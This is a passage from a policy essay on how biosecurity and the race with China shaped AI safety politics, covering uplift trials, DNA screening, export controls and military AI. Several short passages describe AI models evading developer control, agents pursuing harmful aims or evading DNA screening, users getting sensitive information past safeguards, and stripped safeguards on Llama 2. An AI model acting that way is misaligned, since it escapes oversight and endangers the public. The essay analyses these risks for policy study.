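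The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the concern about biology but did not propose licensing. It recommended that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including CBRN weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* urged CAISI to design its tests around the worst outcomes. The plan treated control of AI systems mainly as a subject for research, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

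California went further two months later with SB 53, a law regulating the largest AI developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. The second and third categories can apply to a model acting by itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, lists loss of control alongside CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

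Legislators left loss of control off their lists of risks when they wrote purely about national security, as in the Romney framework, but kept it in broader safety rules. How much a listing matters depends on the duty attached to it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. It does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, and California cannot use it to stop a release.

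### Who paid for the argument

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, financed much of the work on both pandemics and AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had supported both fields for years before ChatGPT, on the grounds that both concerned possible global catastrophes. Many people in the two fields therefore already knew each other, and linking the two causes took little effort.

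In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and that some of them worked on AI policy. In December he reported that RAND, a research institute that advises the government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had played a large part in drafting Biden's order. Amodei had cited similar warnings by RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, in his Senate testimony. Critics feared that this network would shift Congress's attention from harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes, and steer it towards licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies.

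This reporting explains how detailed proposals came to be ready when the policy window opened, but it is weaker evidence that donors bought the conclusions. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, as any think tank would. Its publications are more persuasive evidence of this. Weeks after Politico's article, RAND published a study that found no significant help from AI in planning a biological attack. The largest laboratory trial on the subject also failed to find the effect that many biosecurity experts feared, and its backers included Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

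Donors have more influence over which questions researchers study. The trial that had 153 people spend a summer in a laboratory needed funding, and nobody has funded one on that scale for most other dangers of AI.

### What the experiments found

In the first public demonstration, in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, students without scientific training asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them information that could help with an attack. But Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control group. It therefore could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

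In a RAND study published in January 2024, teams were randomly assigned to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, and experts then judged how workable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report that the study had 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about two times in three. OpenAI published a study the same month with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023.

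Test scores then rose quickly. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported on a test of practical virology problems that researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities had written. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to build biological weapons.

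A good score on a written test does not show that a model can help a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested for such help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with nobody to teach them. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

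Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the one people feared. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those with AI models had a lower opinion of them at the end than near the beginning.

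The trial does not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concedes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models but does little to rule out a modest one.

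SecureBio and RAND later went through the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This may explain why models that beat virologists on paper helped so little. Many people had assumed the reason was that laboratory skill comes from practice and can't be taught by text. The finding is less reassuring than it seems, because developers can correct wrong answers more easily than they can give somebody manual skill.

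The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported on 57 novices who attempted eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. Their lead over the experts is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The more worrying result is that about 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

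Later in 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had people with a little scientific education plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts who did not know which plans involved a model sometimes rated the instructions as equal to an expert's. But the study confirmed a material improvement over public sources only for radiological weapons, and not for biological ones, which are the basis of most of the political argument. It also shows that a model can give expert-level help, the phrase in California's law, without measurably improving on what people can do with public sources.

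Experts who test the models by hand tend to be more alarmed. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that one chatbot had described how to make a pathogen resist treatment and had suggested further steps without being asked, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies replied that such answers repeat public information and do not enable real harm. Relman can recognise a dangerous answer, which a novice usually cannot, so his experience may tell us more about what a trained attacker would gain, which no large trial has yet measured.

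Amodei's forecast has therefore partly come true. By mid-2025, models could provide much of the information he had described as missing, but beginners who used them still could not do the laboratory work. However, the trial ended two years after his forecast, which had another year to run. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

### Acting before there is proof

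Critics of the biosecurity argument objected most strongly when advocates used it against open models, whose developers publish the model files so that anyone can run and modify them. In 2023, papers calling for limits on these models relied on the MIT classroom exercise and on a hackathon run by some of the same researchers. Hackathon participants asked Meta's open Llama 2 model, and a copy with its safeguards removed, for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The altered copy gave some of them nearly all the key information. Like the classroom exercise, the hackathon had no comparison group using only a search engine. It showed that people can remove a model's safeguards, which matters, but not that the model gave participants more than they could have found by searching.

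In 2024, researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani proposed that anyone who wants to restrict open models should show their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what existing technology already makes possible. They concluded that the research was too thin to show this for most kinds of misuse. The Commerce Department reached a similar view that July and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. This was right on the evidence of the time, because advocates had shown that harm was possible and presented this as if it measured how much risk the models added.

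Advocates reply that governments can't wait for complete evidence before putting safeguards in place, because that evidence might be an epidemic. A company can withdraw a chatbot or add a filter, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The lack of an attack so far is a poor objection, because successful attacks would be rare in any case.

How much a little help from AI matters depends on how many steps an attack has. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that an attacker with a 50 percent chance of completing each of seven steps will succeed less than 1 percent of the time. If AI made one step certain, the attacker's chance of success would still be under 2 percent. But if AI raised the odds at every step from 50 to 70 percent, the attacker would succeed about 8 percent of the time, ten times as often as before. Modest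 uplift is therefore harmless if AI helps with only one step but alarming if it helps with all of them, and it is not possible to tell from the trials so far which is closer to the truth.

A test of marginal risk compares a new model with what is already available, so it does not measure how much help either one gives. Before releasing Beam, its developers gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The sample was small, with one extreme outlier, and the result was not statistically significant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the study could not establish this because it had no group working without either model. Comparing each release with the last one also makes every increase in risk look small, even if the total keeps growing.

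Precautions are easiest to defend when they impose little burden and do not depend on knowing exactly how capable the models are. One such measure does not involve AI developers.

### Screening DNA instead of models

Scientists have been able to rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA for more than 20 years, and companies make such DNA to order. To screen an order, the supplier checks whether it matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The idea predates the debate about AI. Edward You, a former FBI agent, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials were working on screening in 2008 and that the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

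Concern about AI helped turn the guidance into a requirement. Biden's 2023 order required agencies to make research funding conditional on buying DNA from suppliers that screen orders. When Trump revoked the order, AI developers no longer had to report to the government, but the screening requirement remained. Trump asked for a stronger version in May 2025, and the AI Action Plan repeated the recommendation two months later.

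According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House published the new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will apply fully from October 2027. Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of genetic code, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

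This is the kind of binding standard, with independent testing and real penalties, that advocates have failed to get for AI models. It still has large gaps. Privately funded laboratories are exempt, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology has to run the system without guaranteed funding. Kevin Esvelt, who had worked on the MIT classroom exercise, welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that machines already in use remain a risk, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without ordering DNA.

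It is hard to say how much credit the argument about AI deserves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and a number of biosecurity incidents. Suppliers that already screen want their competitors to bear the same cost. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, makes this case in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*), but Congress had not passed it when the White House acted.

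The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also asked Congress to make screening compulsory. In an open letter described in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they cite the danger that AI will make the knowledge needed for biological weapons easier to obtain. They are probably sincere, and the measure is a good one. It also suits them, because their products supply the new reason for the rule but another industry would have to follow it.

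AI may also weaken DNA screening. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at tasks that include evading screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write on behalf of Sentinel Bio that many current screening methods may be inadequate without changes, and that the organisation might one day have to give screening a lower priority. The protection screening offers is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly AI models improve.

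### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government moved a step further from regulation when it announced a laboratory that would use AI against disease. The official text, which the St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted in *Great Britain*, confirms £100 million of government funding for the AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more in kind, as credits for using their models, computing power, technical support and access to their most capable systems.

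The lab will be an independent non-profit, and its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Unlike the AI taskforce of 2023, it has to deliver something similar to the Vaccine Taskforce's work. Its aims are useful, and a natural pandemic would justify them just as well, but none of them places a duty on an AI company. The danger of bioweapons, once a reason to restrain frontier models, is now a reason to give the government more of them.

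*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the lab would help Britain lead the world in AI safety and security. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and previously advised the prime minister on AI, praised the lab on the company's behalf. The companies gain goodwill and a public customer that will build its methods around their products, while the government gains tools it could hardly develop alone. Neither has much reason to bring up requiring a licence to release models.

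The lab's funding does not appear to have come out of the AI Security Institute's budget. The same package gave the institute another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The institute's researchers study loss of control as well as weapons.

### A danger without a control group

Uplift studies assume that a person intends harm and the model only helps. If an AI system pursued a harmful aim of its own, there would be no user to compare with others, so a trial like that of Hong and colleagues would not detect the problem, however many people took part. To detect it, researchers have to observe what the system does when it has tools, a goal and little supervision.

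So far, the connection between biology and loss of control is hypothetical. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one by itself. The article still treats it as a serious question whether agents with broad research goals and weak oversight might take dangerous steps that nobody requested. Training models to refuse malicious users would not help in that case, but DNA screening would, because a supplier that checks its customers would also obstruct an AI agent that placed an order.

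The evidence is mixed on whether the focus on weapons drew attention away from loss of control. Biosecurity gave governments a reason to hire people who can test frontier models, and in Britain some of those people went on to study deception, which supports Amodei's idea of practice. The Romney framework counts against that idea, because its licensing body would have had to ignore everything except the four listed threats. Nobody knows what researchers and legislators would have done with the same time and money without the bioweapons argument, and many of them might have done nothing about AI.

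A less obvious drawback of uplift studies is that they give officials a number, and officials may conclude from a low number that AI is not dangerous. The 5.2 percent figure in the laboratory trial describes what beginners achieved in eight weeks with 2025 models. It does not measure whether those models would have obeyed their developers.

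## National security and the race with China

Unlike the bioweapons argument, which involves an unknown terrorist, the race argument is about a specific country. By 2022 both American parties saw rivalry with China as a central task of foreign policy, so an advocate who could connect AI safety with China could be sure of an audience. The connection is not obvious, because safety advocates want people to build powerful AI carefully, and perhaps later, while anyone in a race wants to build it first. Two widely read texts, from 2024 and 2025, were attempts to reconcile these aims.

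### A lead to spend on safety

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. He expected artificial general intelligence as early as 2027. He thought AI systems would then take over AI research, compress years of progress into months and produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. As Lawfare pointed out, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same forecasts.

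Aschenbrenner's case for a race, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers would do decades of weapons development in that time. Such a lead might even allow a country to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them.

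He then argued that China could catch up by making adequate chips, building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the rest from American AI companies, which protected their secrets badly. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence could dominate other countries and make his rule at home permanent, with robot police who would never join a revolt.

Aschenbrenner brought in safety only after this. If two countries are two months apart, neither dares to stop and check whether it can control its systems. A country with a two-year lead could delay for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to safety research. Aschenbrenner called this cashing in part of the lead. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

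"The Project", the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the American government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, their researchers would move to a secure site, and democratic allies would join. Other countries would share in the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. It predicted that the government would change its mind as suddenly as it had in March 2020, when the country went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks.

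Aschenbrenner's plan serves some of the safety advocates' aims. Intelligence agencies would guard the model files, and officials could halt a training run, which is more power than any licensing scheme would give them. But no law would require them to use that power, and Aschenbrenner thought that people who proposed licences and safety standards were making a "category error" about a military technology. His argument favours fast development until the United States is comfortably ahead, and any slowdown would have to wait until then.

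Nothing in this argument ensures that a government would ever use its lead to slow down. Officials who had treated a rival's success as a mortal danger for years would have to let that rival narrow the gap, on the advice of researchers whose measurements were ambiguous. Aschenbrenner described this dilemma, in which officials weigh a three-month delay against reports of stolen model files, and admitted that he was not confident a government project would handle it well. The Manhattan Project, his model, is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and nearly all of them kept working after Germany surrendered.

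### Deterrence instead of victory

Nine months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) started from similar premises but rejected the government project. Dan Hendrycks had helped organise the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company that had just won a large defence contract.

The paper describes three dangers. A state might use advanced AI to dominate other states, terrorists might obtain AI systems as capable as expert hackers and virologists, or developers might lose control of their systems, especially if they let AI do AI research at high speed with little supervision. The paper then rejects three responses. It argues that leaving the companies alone addresses none of the dangers, and that a moratorium would fail without a way to verify and enforce it. A new Manhattan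 Project would need an enormous data centre, which China could see from space and would interpret as a bid for supremacy.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if the United States came close to superintelligence, Chinese leaders would expect it either to keep control of the system and dominate them, or to lose control and endanger everyone. In both cases they would want to stop the project, and could do so by corrupting the training run with a cyberattack, cutting the power or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. American leaders would have the same motive and means against a Chinese project. Since both sides know this, neither should try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the cold war, and think it already describes the situation of the two powers.

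The strategy has two other parts. Governments should keep AI chips and model files away from terrorists and rogue states, much as they guard enriched uranium. They should also strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI, for instance by making chips at home so they depend less on Taiwan.

Unlike most security arguments about AI, MAIM makes loss of control a matter of national security. A careless American project would threaten China even if no American wished China harm, so China would have a selfish reason to object to the carelessness. MAIM also offers a way to restrain the most dangerous kind of development without requiring the two governments to trust each other. But it restrains only a bid for superintelligence, so companies could go on improving their models as fast as they liked, with no new duty to test them.

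A state would have difficulty knowing when to sabotage a rival's AI project. A missile launch is visible, but an AI project may reach the threshold for sabotage through better software, with no change to the outside of the building. Sabotage could also fail, or start the war it was meant to prevent. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that any superpower would act if a rival were turning its lead into permanent dominance. They concluded that threats of sabotage are coming anyway, and governments can only choose whether to stabilise them. That is a fair point about motives, but it does not show that spies would notice a rival's progress in time.

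The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, recommended the strategy to policymakers as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership". The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 did not mention any country.

### Export controls on AI chips

The most substantial policy that fits the race argument predates both texts. On 7 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US Commerce Department required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It intended to refuse most applications. Officials said that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights, but did not mention loss of control.

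The new rules followed years of work by people who wanted a harder policy on China. President Trump's first administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and had pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on such machines. Three weeks before the new rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and must keep as large a lead as possible.

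Donors who cared about AI safety also played a less visible part in the export controls. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The center's researchers worked out in detail which chips and machines China could not make for itself. Several of them, including the founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. But the researchers generally made their case in terms of military power and the advantage of democracies. The motive for the controls came from China hawks, while safety donors paid for some of the expertise that made the controls precise. Without that expertise, the government would probably still have imposed controls, but they would perhaps have been clumsier.

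Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker versions for China that stayed just within the limits. The Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its broadest rule, which limited how many chips most countries could buy. It also required a licence to export the files of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This requirement came closest to safety advocates' concerns, because it treated the model itself as dangerous. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule in May, two days before companies had to comply.

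For chips sold to China, the new administration's policy went back and forth:

- In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped the sales.
- In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue.
- In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.
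- In January 2026 the Commerce Department put this into its rules, replacing the presumption of refusal with a review of each case.

Both supporters and opponents of loosening the export controls on chips appealed to the race with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia made a similar argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed loosening the controls, and compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Hawks in both parties agreed with him, and in October 2025 the Senate passed a measure that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. The president wanted a trade deal, and the alliance of safety advocates and hawks could not protect the controls.

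The controls had an effect while they were strict. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Whether this made anyone safer depends on whether Aschenbrenner is right to assume that the country in front will use its lead to be careful. The controls slow Chinese developers but require nothing of American ones. They may help safety more in the long run if officials learn to track chips, because two governments that agreed to limit training would need a way to check where the chips were.

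### Other uses of the race

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined how AI companies replied. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, and gave national security as one reason.

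Anthropic supported the goal of maintaining American dominance. It asked officials to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and warned that an energy shortage might drive developers abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, treats the three submissions as variants of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the argument that governments should give up safety rules to win. This is fair to OpenAI and Google, which used China as a reason to get rid of state laws, but less fair to Anthropic, which asked for government testing and stricter chip controls. Anthropic's remark about barriers seems to have concerned the government's own use of AI. But even Anthropic's requests were milder than the compulsory safety tests that Amodei had proposed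 in his 2023 Senate testimony. He had also used the race argument there, saying that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

According to Abiri, the case for sacrificing regulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed improves security on balance. He disputes all three, with his strongest evidence against the first. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. This comparison covers only released models and does not show how many months apart the companies are. Still, the shrinking gap is a problem for Aschenbrenner as well as for the deregulators, since his plan needs a lead large enough to give some of it up.

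Abiri finds similar reasoning in Beijing. Xi Jinping has told party officials to master high-end chips, and in 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services before release. But they still required security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the state, so China gave up only part of its regulation.

American politicians took the argument furthest. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to copy European rules. The same month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. The ban would have blocked laws such as California's SB 53, the closest that advocates in the United States have come to obtaining a binding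 safety standard.

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Peter Kyle had renamed Britain's institute to stress national security, but Lutnick complained that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would still test models for national security risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American products abroad.

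Testing therefore continued, but partly as a service to American industry. That September CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat Communist Party narratives. Such findings help people choose a model, but they also help DeepSeek's American competitors market theirs. An institute with these duties has little reason to ask whether all developers are moving too fast.

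### Protecting a country or protecting everyone

Aschenbrenner's approach has a poor historical record, if the political scientist Nathan Sears is right. In 2023 Sears used securitisation theory to study attempts since the 1940s to make governments treat certain dangers as threats to all of humanity rather than to a single state. His cases include atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, climate change and AI. Sears found that these attempts failed when the great powers could not agree on the common danger, and that competing claims of danger to the nation usually prevailed.

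The atomic bomb is the clearest example of national security winning out over an appeal to humanity. After 1945 some of the scientists who had built it campaigned for international control of atomic energy, and the United States put a plan to the United Nations. Each superpower then decided that losing an arms race was the more urgent threat. Appeals to humanity worked better on the ozone hole, and partly succeeded in limiting biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

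A government that fears a rival typically resorts to secrecy and speed. A danger that all countries share requires inspections and mutual restraint, which secrecy and speed make harder. Belief in a race can also persist when the facts don't support it, as in the late 1950s, when Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. This worsens the problem with Aschenbrenner's lead, because officials would have to stop thinking of AI as a race before they could use up the lead that this thinking had persuaded them to build.

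There are two good replies. First, Sears may have cause and effect reversed, because governments sometimes arm themselves after cooperation has failed. He also defines failure as a response too weak to reduce the danger, which makes failure more likely to coincide with national rivalry. Second, if neither a treaty nor a pause is attainable, a well-guarded government laboratory may be better than an appeal that everyone ignores. Aschenbrenner would certainly agree, though he spends very little of his long essay on whether a pause is possible.

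Sears's finding counts less against MAIM, because deterrence only requires each government to protect itself, and restraint is supposed to follow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was partly a bargain of this kind between superpowers that trusted each other very little.

### A prophecy that fulfils itself

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, written a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht questions whether the security establishment was going to take over AI. Plenty of evidence supported his doubts. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Private investors were paying for American progress, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to keep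 out.

Many people predicted the opposite, and Leicht points out that they stood to gain from it. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and firms that sold AI to the military could attract investors more easily. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product might agree to make a strategic asset safe. Once these influential groups treated the change as certain, others adapted their proposals to it, and each adaptation made the change more likely. Leicht joked that the next step was to rename the safety institute. Britain had just renamed its own, and the United States followed within three months.

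He lists several drawbacks. Officials can dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence, and can take decisions out of public debate. The change is hard to reverse, because the Pentagon doesn't readily give up a budget item. Military competition may also encourage more corner-cutting than commercial competition does, so safety advocates might gain an audience but fail to persuade it to go slowly.

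Aschenbrenner had already answered part of this by insisting that he was mainly describing what would happen. Whether people liked it or not, he argued, no government would leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. Leicht concedes that an external shock could prove this right. By early 2026 the Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and was threatening to compel the company to supply its technology. That looks like the future both men had in mind, but it does not settle their disagreement about the cause. Officials may have been acting on a prediction such as Aschenbrenner's, or the models may simply have become useful to the military.

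### Lower standards for military AI

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a different complaint, that talk of an arms race has led people to accept AI systems that are not safe enough for military use. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, and Heidy Khlaaf had criticised Britain's renamed institute on similar grounds.

They compare AI with nuclear engineering, where the cold war did not have this effect. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, helped invent modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He separated the question of how likely a system is to kill people, which engineers estimate, from the question of how much risk to accept, which the public and its representatives decide. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year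 per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

No society has set a threshold for acceptable risk from AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own, using the fear of China and speculation about extinction to justify rapid adoption. These groups have also borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. A "safety case", for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets an agreed threshold for a particular use. Without an agreed threshold, it cannot show that the system is safe enough. Enemies can also exploit an army's reliance on unreliable models, so rapid adoption might leave the United States weaker against China. Lower military standards may also spread to hospitals and power stations, because civilian regulators sometimes copy them.

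This is a strong criticism of the race argument, and of companies that sell models to armies. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they blame the fear of extinction. A system with even a small chance of killing everyone would fail any limit Starr might have proposed, so people who believe in that danger have reason to want stricter thresholds. Many of them oppose military adoption altogether. But Khlaaf and Myers West are right that an argument about China can lead such people into alliances where others set the standard.

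Anthropic refused a military use of its AI, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The government then invoked national security against the company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began in contract negotiations. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and objected to a supplier deciding how it could conduct operations. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk. Military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with it.

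Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law on defence procurement. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the label had historically been for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon also used a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers federal purchasing generally. Companies must challenge decisions under that law directly in the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

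In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond before blacklisting it. An internal Pentagon memo had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level.

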